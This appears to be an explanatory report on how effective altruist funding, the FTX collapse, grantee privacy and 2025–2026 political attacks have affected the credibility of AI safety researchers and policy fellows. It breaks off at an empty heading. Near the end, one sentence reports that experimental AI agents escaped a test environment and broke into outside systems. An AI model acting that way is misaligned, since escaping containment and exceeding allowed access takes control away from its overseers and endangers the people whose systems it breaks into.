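# Effective altruist funding and the credibility of AI safety researchers after FTX

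## Why did EA money become a reputational question after FTX?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. It began around 2010 with a focus on global poverty. Its members later took up the treatment of farmed animals and the risk of global catastrophes, including those caused by artificial intelligence. Many people in the movement think that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help someone build weapons, and they pay researchers to work on preventing this. The technical part of this work is usually called AI safety, while the part concerned with laws and institutions is called AI policy.

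The movement's way of choosing causes explains why so much of the money for this work came from so few places. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest of the funders discussed here, ranks causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. AI safety ranked well as a neglected cause. Companies racing to build AI have reason to underspend on safety because they collect the rewards of moving fast while other people bear much of the risk, and in 2015 hardly any foundation was making up the difference. A donor who finds and funds a neglected field will end up as one of its main funders, which helps the field's budget but can make it look less independent.

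### The funders and who pays for them

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The organization became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still funds most of its grants. Coefficient Giving says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

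The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. It was part of EA Funds, which pools many people's donations and lets a few fund managers decide where they go. The LTFF made mostly small grants, many to individual AI safety researchers. It started in 2017, and its managers announced its closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, with about $3.7 million left to distribute. Researchers who come to EA Funds today apply to its successor, which *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes as a funder of early-stage work on AI safety and governance. The LTFF was never wholly separate from the larger funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave money to EA Funds. An EA Funds announcement preserved on Longterm Wiki shows that the LTFF's chair was for a time also on Open Philanthropy's staff, before the two organisations began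 to separate.

The FTX Future Fund, which had no direct tie to the LTFF despite the similar name, lasted less than nine months. It opened in February 2022, mainly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's best-known donor. According to Howcroft's (2023) Reuters report, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, the fund aimed to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. By the fund's count, AI accounted for 76 of the 262 and about $20 million.

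Some reported figures are much larger. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), an item in the newsletter The Batch based on New York Times reporting, says FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which leaves roughly $30 million for all the others.

The distinction between an investment and a grant mattered a good deal once FTX failed. FTX's investment in Anthropic had given it shares, which its bankruptcy estate, the body that collects FTX's remaining assets to repay the people it owed, could sell. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported the plan to do so. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, a profit of some $800 million, according to the bankruptcy filings summarised by Haqshanas in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining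 Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. A grant leaves the estate nothing to sell, so the estate has to seek the money from the grantee.

### November 2022 from the grantee's side

The five people who ran the Future Fund resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Howcroft dates both events to the Friday, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported on Friday morning that the team had resigned on Thursday. In their public letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They could no longer process grants, and they expected the fund to fail to honour many it had already committed to. They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could, as private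 individuals.

Korbinian Kettnaker, one of the people waiting, had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. He was relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000, but the money had not arrived by November. He told Howcroft that he did not at first connect the news with his own funding. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none, asked to put his place on hold, and left on 1 February. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects.

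Grantees who had already received their money worried instead about clawbacks, which are a bankruptcy estate's legal demands that recipients return money paid out before the collapse. American law offers two main routes. The more common one covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which here meant payments from about 11 August 2022. The other covers payments made in the two years before the filing. It is harder to prove, because the estate must argue that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach, but it can apply to recipients who did nothing wrong and suspected nothing. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so every grant fell within the two-year window. Many grantees could not tell whether their grants could be clawed back, because the money had come through several legal entities, some of them outside the bankruptcy.

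Early posts on the movement's online forum, such as *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money*, advised grantees not to spend the money for the moment. This was harder for someone who paid rent out of a stipend than for an organisation with reserves. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited affected grantees to apply to Open Philanthropy instead, but Open Philanthropy was also pausing most new commitments in these fields and warning that it would have to be more selective.

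Even grantees who wanted to return the money had to be careful. When FTX announced a procedure for voluntary returns, *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned grantees to get a written release of claims in exchange, or the estate might pursue them for the money again. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received its payments to return them by the end of the month and mentioned possible legal action. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with between $100,000 and $2 million from the Future Fund had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to "sit tight".

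For most small grantees, waiting probably worked. According to *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), the court's independent examiner found that FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations and that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing anyone. The estate's lawyers had concluded that the smallest sums would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters. The deadline for new suits passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025) told grantees that they should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the time. For the two years before the deadline, a researcher might have had to hire a lawyer over a small grant, such as one for a summer of reading.

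### Keeping the money or giving it back

Grantees faced an ethical question about whether to keep the money, separate from the legal question of whether the estate could take it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, gave the clearest public answer. *Funding from FTX* confirms that ARC received a grant of $1.25 million and states that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the sum aside and promised to return it once it could do so responsibly, but said it might reconsider if the customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back.

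That unlikely condition was nearly met. In February 2024 a lawyer for FTX told the court that full repayment was achievable but not guaranteed, and by October the court had approved a plan to pay out up to $16.3 billion, according to CoinDesk (2024). ARC still returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

ARC avoided presenting its decision as a rule for others. It had spent little of the money and had other supporters ready to replace it. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent theirs, particularly on projects they would not have started without FTX. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and other services for AI safety researchers, had already spent or contractually committed its FTX money by the time of the bankruptcy. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and asked Open Philanthropy for funds to repay creditors, but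 Open Philanthropy declined.

Individuals had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, one grantee considers what to do with $6,000 left unspent. A commenter pointed out that if a charity passes a fraudster's $500,000 on to cancer research and later has to repay it, the charity is not much worse off than if it had never received the gift. But individuals, the commenter said, have done the work and spent the wages, and must cover the loss alone. An American student who had received more than $150,000 was trying to return it when Howcroft called, and asked not to be named.

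Large institutions mostly agreed to return their FTX money. Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* reported that Stanford, where Bankman-Fried's father taught law, had pledged to return its gifts. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), equalled everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

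Whether a grantee returned FTX money gives outsiders only weak evidence of its character. Effective Ventures paid under a legal settlement, and the non-profits behind the $70 million faced a possible lawsuit. A grantee who didn't return the money may have already spent it. ARC's decision is stronger evidence than most because ARC still had the money when it announced the decision in 2022, and it explained its reasons publicly.

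### Three ways a grant could cost credibility

Credibility here means how much a given audience believes a researcher's claims and is willing to work with that researcher. Funding could lower it because the money came from wrongdoing, because people assume the funder steers the conclusions, or because the grant marks the researcher as a member of a group they distrust. People who argue about EA money often switch between these reasons, even though each requires quite different evidence.

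**Money from wrongdoing.** The facts about FTX's wrongdoing are settled. A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024, according to CourtDaemon's *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*. McGreevy (2026), in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, reports that an appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence in June 2026. The wrongdoing bears on a grantee's judgement, meaning what they knew, what they could have found out, and what they did with the money afterwards, but not on whether their theorem is correct.

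Some people knew much more than others. In the comments under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, a member of Lightcone's staff wrote that almost everyone they had consulted in the movement's leadership had told them to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though nobody expected fraud on a wide scale. Lightcone took his money anyway, reasoning that it is acceptable to take openly given money from someone whose values one thinks are bad, and that doing so leaves better donors with more to spend elsewhere. But the same staff member had steered Lightcone to another funder for a property loan, to avoid a longer entanglement. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. A doctoral student who answered the Future Fund's open call in March 2022 had probably heard neither the warnings nor the arguments for ignoring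 them.

**Presumed steering.** People can suspect a funder of steering research even if it has committed no crime. A grantee may soften a conclusion for fear of losing the next grant, or a funder may choose people who already agree with it. Another commenter on the resignation letter, who was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, suggested that grantees publicly state their reservations about a funder on the day they accept its money. The commenter argued that if this became a habit, criticising a funder would be more normal and less risky, so grantees would have less to fear. The commenter also thought that many EA grantmakers already took criticism well. The institute had published a great deal of criticism of Open Philanthropy, its largest funder ever, and the commenter did not think this had hurt its chances of getting more money.

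That is some evidence against pressure, though it is a grantee's own impression, and a well-known institute can speak more freely than a student on a first grant. It is not evidence about selection. In *Closing the LTFF*, a fund manager recalls gradually adjusting which grants to consider to fit the legal and operational limits of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The manager was writing about legal and reputational risk, and does not describe rejecting anyone for their views. Still, a funder's constraints can determine which research gets done without anyone pressuring a researcher.

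An EA grant can hurt a researcher's reputation simply by suggesting that they belong to the movement, even if they have never been to an EA meeting and applied because the grant paid their tuition. Avoiding the label has limited effect. Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name never mentions effective altruism, yet the association persists. Hostility to the movement has also continued for years after FTX's collapse. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026), an opinion piece by an economist, appeared in the magazine Fortune on 5 December 2026, illustrated with a picture of Bankman-Fried. Some grantees ask funders to keep their names private for reasons like these, and politicians have made use of the association. Surveys are needed to measure how many people think less of grantees because of it.

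All three objections apply to FTX money, although the fear of losing the next grant ended when the fund did. Only the suspicion of steering and the badge apply to money from Open Philanthropy. That money comes mostly from a fortune made at Facebook and Asana, and Open Philanthropy said during the collapse that none of the funds it directed were exposed to FTX. The same two objections apply to the LTFF, which spent its own donors' gifts. The LTFF is part of EA Funds, which was then a project of Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures had taken FTX money, but it repaid the full 2022 amount in a settlement.

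Returning a grant is therefore only a partial remedy. ARC's repayment dealt with the claim that it was holding other people's money. It could not show that ARC's research would have been the same under another funder, and anyone who distrusts effective altruists can still read on ARC's website that FTX chose to fund it.

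## Why do some grantees ask for privacy, and how have funders responded?

EA Funds made public reports optional for its grantees on 13 November 2021, about a year before FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX therefore did not create the demand for privacy, though it may have added to it. According to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021), individuals and new organisations could decline a report with very little effect on their chance of a grant, while an established organisation that declined might slightly lower its chances. EA Funds was usually willing to leave individuals' names out of an organisation's report. If fund managers felt uneasy about making a grant privately with EA Funds money, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or another large funder.

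Funders can make a grant private by publishing no report on it, or anonymise it by publishing the sum and purpose without the grantee's name. The Long-Term Future Fund made its first anonymised grant in November 2020, after hearing that its detailed write-ups might put people off applying. According to the fund's *November 2020* (2020), up to $40,000 went to a doctoral student in technical AI safety whose university salary was low enough to interfere with the research. The student strongly preferred not to have a personal write-up.

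Asya Bergal, who then chaired the LTFF and had co-written the 2021 announcement, said several people had told EA Funds they were not applying because of the reports. Some worried about future jobs. Others might want money for mental health support and not want that widely known. A past LTFF grantee had written on the EA Forum, about the 2020 grant, that being known as well funded doesn't always help a graduate student.

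Some research is also sensitive. The LTFF paid $17,000 to an anonymous researcher who was looking for security weaknesses in new biotechnology, where a detailed public account might help someone exploit them. But a fund manager wrote on the forum that such cases were a small minority of privacy requests, and did not want to use them as an excuse for the rest.

People discussing the LTFF's private grants on the forum suspected that some grantees, especially those early in their careers, did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. One manager, in a note on a $71,000 grant for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets, thought that EA connections had probably been a mild advantage in 2022 and were a moderate liability in 2023. The grantee, whose project was to consult officials and industry experts, still considered the connection an advantage.

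### How many grantees asked

Two LTFF reports, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), give figures for consecutive periods. The percentages below are shares of all the grants, or all the money, that the fund paid out in each period.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 327 grants, $12.16M | 141 grants, $5.36M |
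| No public report | 52 grants (15.9%), $1.41M (11.6%) | 13 grants (9.2%), $529,819 (9.9%) |
| Anonymised report | no separate figure | 25 grants (17.7%), $790,251 (14.7%) |
| Both together | no figure | 38 grants (27.0%), $1.32M (24.6%) |

These numbers don't show whether requests for privacy rose or fell after FTX. The share went from 16% of grants to 9% by one count and to 27% by another. The second report counts anonymised grants separately and the first does not, so some of the 52 might have chosen anonymity if the fund had offered it to them more clearly. The first period also includes more than ten months before the bankruptcy and less than six after it. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications in the first period and 19.3% in the second, so a change in the share asking for privacy could reflect a change in who received grants. The totals also don't separate the reasons for the requests,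 so nobody can use them to count the people who were avoiding the EA name.

Grantees commonly asked for privacy, and in the first period they did so mainly for small grants. The average private grant was then about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for other grants. By the second period the difference had disappeared. The average private grant was about $41,000, but there were only thirteen, so one or two large grants could account for the change.

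### Donors who want to see where the money goes

Donors objected within weeks of the 2021 announcement. One asked EA Funds to publish at least totals by purpose, such as $100,000 in a quarter for mental health support. This donor doubted that such grants were a good way to improve the long-term future, and said that without any report they would never learn the fund was making them. Bergal liked the suggestion but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being counted in even broad categories.

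In April 2022 the new interim head of EA Funds reassured donors that their money would not go to projects they couldn't see, because EA Funds referred private grants to private funders. This is hard to reconcile with the figures above, in which Bergal and colleagues counted 52 private grants among the LTFF's own and only two applications that it referred to other funders.

The FTX bankruptcy made donors more suspicious. Four days after the filing, a commenter on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that do not disclose where their money goes. Others complained that the managers could be funding charities run by their friends, and that any misuse of the money would damage the whole movement. One donor objected more narrowly to the marketing. The interim head had described EA Funds as mostly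 suitable for donors happy to rely on its managers' judgement, but Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, was recommending funds, including EA Funds' own, to "most people".

The managers replied that the great majority of projects had public reports, that trustees oversaw large grants, and that uncomfortable donors could give to organisations they already trusted. One manager, hurt by a comparison with con artists, tried to work out how to disprove the charge and found it practically impossible without sophisticated audits. The manager argued that a charity would have to name its donors as well as its grantees to show that nobody was siphoning off money, and that charities normally leave such checks to accountants and auditors. The donor who had made the comparison did not believe the manager was dishonest and suspected that most of the private grants were small and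 sensible, but complained that donors had no way of checking.

I think auditors answer only part of this complaint. 

An audit can show that the money reached the grantee, but not whether a manager's friend deserved it. The LTFF had tried a better approach in 2020, when it asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside the fund, to review the anonymous student's grant. Shah found it clearly worth funding, though he had a minor worry that the student might leave safety work after graduating. A review like this reveals the grantee's name to only one more person, which seems a small loss of privacy.

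Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund and the main author of the second report, had also "updated slightly against" anonymous grants over the year. Zhang thought that some grantees now asked for anonymity only because having a public funding source can be annoying. This was understandable for each grantee, but it left everyone else knowing less about who pays for research. At least one other manager disagreed.

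In the forum discussion of the 52 private grants, another participant from the fund distinguished between wanting to be associated with the movement and wanting to be publicly seen as associated with it. The participant said that almost all LTFF grantees already moved in EA circles and took ideas from them, and that most who asked for privacy only wanted to keep this from becoming widely known. If so, privacy helps protect grantees from readers who would dismiss their work because of the EA label, but it doesn't reduce any influence a funder has on the work, and it withholds information readers would need to judge that influence.

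One proposed compromise was to let donors restrict their gifts to public grants. Suppose that a fund spends 10% of its grant money on anonymous grants and that 80% of its donations carry this restriction. Of every $100, the fund must spend $80 on public grants, but it can still take the $10 for anonymous grants from the remaining $20. The fund would not have to change its spending until more than 90% of donations carried the restriction. But half of the unrestricted donors' money would now go to anonymous grants, and a fund manager expected this to deter those donors well before the 90% limit. A commenter preferred to vary privacy with grant size, with generous protection for junior researchers and less for someone receiving $200,000 a year.

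### A grantee's choice, with invented numbers

A grantee has to weigh the harm from an open association against the greater harm of a hidden one coming out. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher who takes a public grant has a 30% chance of losing 10 units of reputation, for an expected loss of 3 units. With a private grant, the researcher loses nothing if it stays private but 20 units if someone exposes it, because people then object to the concealment as well as to the funder.

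The private grant is the better choice if the chance of exposure is below 15%, the point at which its expected loss equals the public grant's loss of 3 units. At a 10% chance, the private grant's expected loss is 0.10 × 20, or 2 units, and at 20% it is 4 units.

The chance of exposure also grows over a career. If it is 2% each year, independently of other years, it passes 15% in the ninth year and reaches about 18% after ten. A student who needs privacy only until the next job application may therefore be right to ask for it, while someone who expects to spend decades advising governments may not be. The result also depends on the assumption that exposure always does harm. If only 30% of exposures do harm, the private grant remains better until the chance of exposure reaches 50%.

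The funder's promise covers only what the funder chooses to publish. A commenter on the 2021 announcement pointed out that EA Funds' parent, Effective Ventures, listed its grantees in its annual trustees' report, except individuals and those receiving less than £25,000. Organisations with larger grants therefore could not count on anonymity, although the commenter believed there was an exception where disclosure would cause "serious prejudice". Another participant could not find a sizeable university grant in the report, so the list may have been incomplete.

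Charity accounts reveal less about individual grantees than about organizations, but individuals may have to disclose the grant themselves. Many journals ask authors to name their funders, and many employers, including universities, require staff to report outside income. A grantee who hides a grant from them breaks a rule as well as disappointing readers, which makes exposure much more damaging. A researcher can avoid this by asking the funder not to report the grant publicly while still telling employers and journals about it.

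### What the funders changed

Funders have also separated, renamed themselves and closed programmes since 2022. Their stated reasons vary a good deal, which suggests that not all of these changes were attempts to distance themselves from the EA name.

In 2023 the LTFF set out to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022. The LTFF's chair, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, was to step down. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The end of the FTX Future Fund had made both organisations more interested in having a visibly independent grantmaker. They hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Of their stated reasons, the closest to a concern about reputation was lowering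 the risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other.

Some of the LTFF's managers helped to start the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) that December. Its launch announcement gave three reasons for focusing on AI: the speed of AI progress, the shortage of safety research and the need for oversight from outside the AI companies (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023). It did not mention EA's reputation. A fund manager later described the fund as something EA donors could recommend to friends in technology who were not part of the movement. That suggests the founders wanted to reach a wider audience, but it does not show that they were ashamed of their existing donors.

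Reputation came up more directly in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of research and charity areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said that working across so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. On the EA Forum, Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also runs Lightcone, guessed that this was partly a euphemism, and that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna wanted to avoid work that could hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in other ways that could harm them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, and added that such work also hurt the movement's brand. His example was research on whether AI systems might have morally important experiences, which he thought could make people believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

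Moskovitz later withdrew his agreement because readers had reduced it to public relations. He had meant a wider set of burdens, including energy, attention, stress and political influence. He wrote that even the example was not about reputation, though many readers would still say it was. The exchange is decent evidence that he considered how a grant would look, but not that appearances decided every withdrawal. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding research on the moral status of AI systems.

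When Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving the next month, it gave more ordinary explanations. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) cites its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures and confusion with better-known organisations. Some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI. Asked on the forum whether its relationship with effective altruism was changing, Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" and said it would keep funding EA organisations.

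The word "Open" had also stood for unusual transparency. The organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but found this hard to keep up as it grew. Its new website shows featured grants for each fund instead of one central database, which probably makes it harder for outsiders to look up everyone it has paid.

The LTFF's managers gave several reasons for closing it in August 2026, including that many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017 and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also mentions unusual grants that created legal difficulties or "reputational risks" for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for EA. So the funder, like some of its grantees, had to worry that the association might harm its reputation. The managers retired the LTFF's name for a different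 reason. They thought its record reflected their own judgement and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, limits private grants more strictly than the policy EA Funds adopted in 2021. It lists grants publicly by default and leaves one out of its database only when the fund and the grantee agree that the work should not be publicised. Even then, it includes the grant in the totals of its regular reports, much as the donor had asked in December 2021.

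## How have politicians and the press used EA funding against AI policy work?

Public grant records show donors where their money goes and give reporters a starting point. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 to train people and place them in AI or biosecurity policy jobs. Of the 15 fellows Good Ventures names, ten went to think tanks and research centres such as the Brookings Institution, and five went into government: one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, one to a Senate subcommittee and three to federal departments and agencies. The programme soon became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and by October 2023 its funding was a political story.

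### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea for the fellowship while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot explains how the fellowship deals with this. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two, usually at $105,000 a year. The fellow and the host decide what the work will be. A 1970 law allows non-profits to fund such placements in Congress and federal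 agencies.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced EA funding to offices that were drafting AI law. Three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for companies building advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks that advise Congress, including more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation that spring and $97 million to CSET in two grants. Nobody quoted in the article disputed these placements or sums.

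The one real factual dispute was over whether the fellowship screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that candidates did not need to share any particular worldview. Both statements can be true, since someone can be interested in a risk and still think it is small. But the wording about shared interests probably put off people who thought the whole subject was a distraction.

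The conflict-of-interest claims concerned Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

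Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant without equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. These replies answer a charge of profiteering reasonably well, but Stretton's rule also covers policy interests, which Open Philanthropy plainly had. Stretton also overreached, because the complaint that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" describes a company paying for fellows, and a foundation with ties to two companies paid for these fellows.

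Politico's sources had the least evidence for their claims about motives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine thought licensing would burden those companies most. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023, so a network that existed to serve both companies would have been pushing a policy that a founder of one of them didn't want.

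The Senate offices mostly answered that senators make their own decisions and that senior staff supervise fellows. Todd Young's office added that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. A month later, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one of several funders; the Chronicle named two others.

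But Zwetsloot had not told Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later gave a partial answer. It reported that Good Ventures donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. Horizon's statement that it had several donors could therefore be true even if it depended heavily on one.

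The Examiner's article, published after August 2025, reused Stretton's quotation about the AI industry but gave a different policy example. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best AI chips. The Examiner noted that many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, and that two of Horizon's own profiles of fellows mentioned work on export controls. Banks's office did not reply when asked whether its fellow had shaped the bill, and the Examiner offered no other evidence that the fellow had. National security hawks also favour such limits, so Banks is unlikely to have needed a fellow to suggest the idea.

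Horizon answered that fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts direct their work. Some evidence supports this. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, but the source was sympathetic to Horizon and relied on impressions from socialising with the fellows.

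### From one fellowship to a whole movement

In October 2025 the accusations broadened from particular offices to AI safety advocates in general. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately suggested that some advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

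The next month Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) summarised the theory as a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires, funded by people such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz, to make the public distrust AI. Sacks was targeting funders, and naming Bankman-Fried alongside Moskovitz made the money sound worse than it was. Bankman-Fried's fund had been defunct for three years, and what FTX gave or promised to AI organisations other than Anthropic would be only about 3% of $1 billion.

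Much heavier attacks came in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over AI risk, in posts that drew 173 million views, and several heads of AI companies then called for ways to slow the most advanced work. President Trump called the fears a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported on 15 September that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

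The department's slogan targeted the movement and named no grant or grantee. The administration said it worried that the safety outlook would let China pull ahead. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw another purpose, which was to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Two days after Scribner's report, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

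Commentators soon moved on to named organisations. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, targeted Anthropic. FTX once held a stake in the company, which gives the word "financial" in the title a basis.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither objection concerns an EA grant or identifies a mistake in METR's tests.

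### Who wrote the memo?

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, attributed it to a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. AFP called it "a White House memo" in a report that eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but Curi and Caputo's account is more reliable because it is more specific and closer to the source. The memo was written for Trump to read, but it was not an official government finding.

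The memo targeted effective altruism and Anthropic, especially its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The memo lists Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network and, under the heading "The Anthropic knot", describes ties that include Daniela Amodei's marriage to the former head of an AI safety funder. Politico had reported the marriage in 2023 as a possible conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy, three years before Trump's allies were using it against Anthropic.

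The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, abortion and veganism without tying them directly to Amodei. Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists, but their denials evidently had little effect.

Grantees came under closer attack on 29 October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described what the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, called a premeditated campaign. In July, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter. Wang linked Encode to effective altruism through its published list of supporters, and Guidelight through its leaders' past jobs and political donations.

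Some of these links are closer than others. Page Hedley, a Guidelight leader, has real ties to EA. Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang also reports that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. That link is weaker because Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, at least a year after the Future Fund closed.

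The dates also don't show that the letter was planned in advance. OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. The letter followed a week later. Organisers who already cared about the subject could have moved that fast without planning it beforehand.

### Money on the other side

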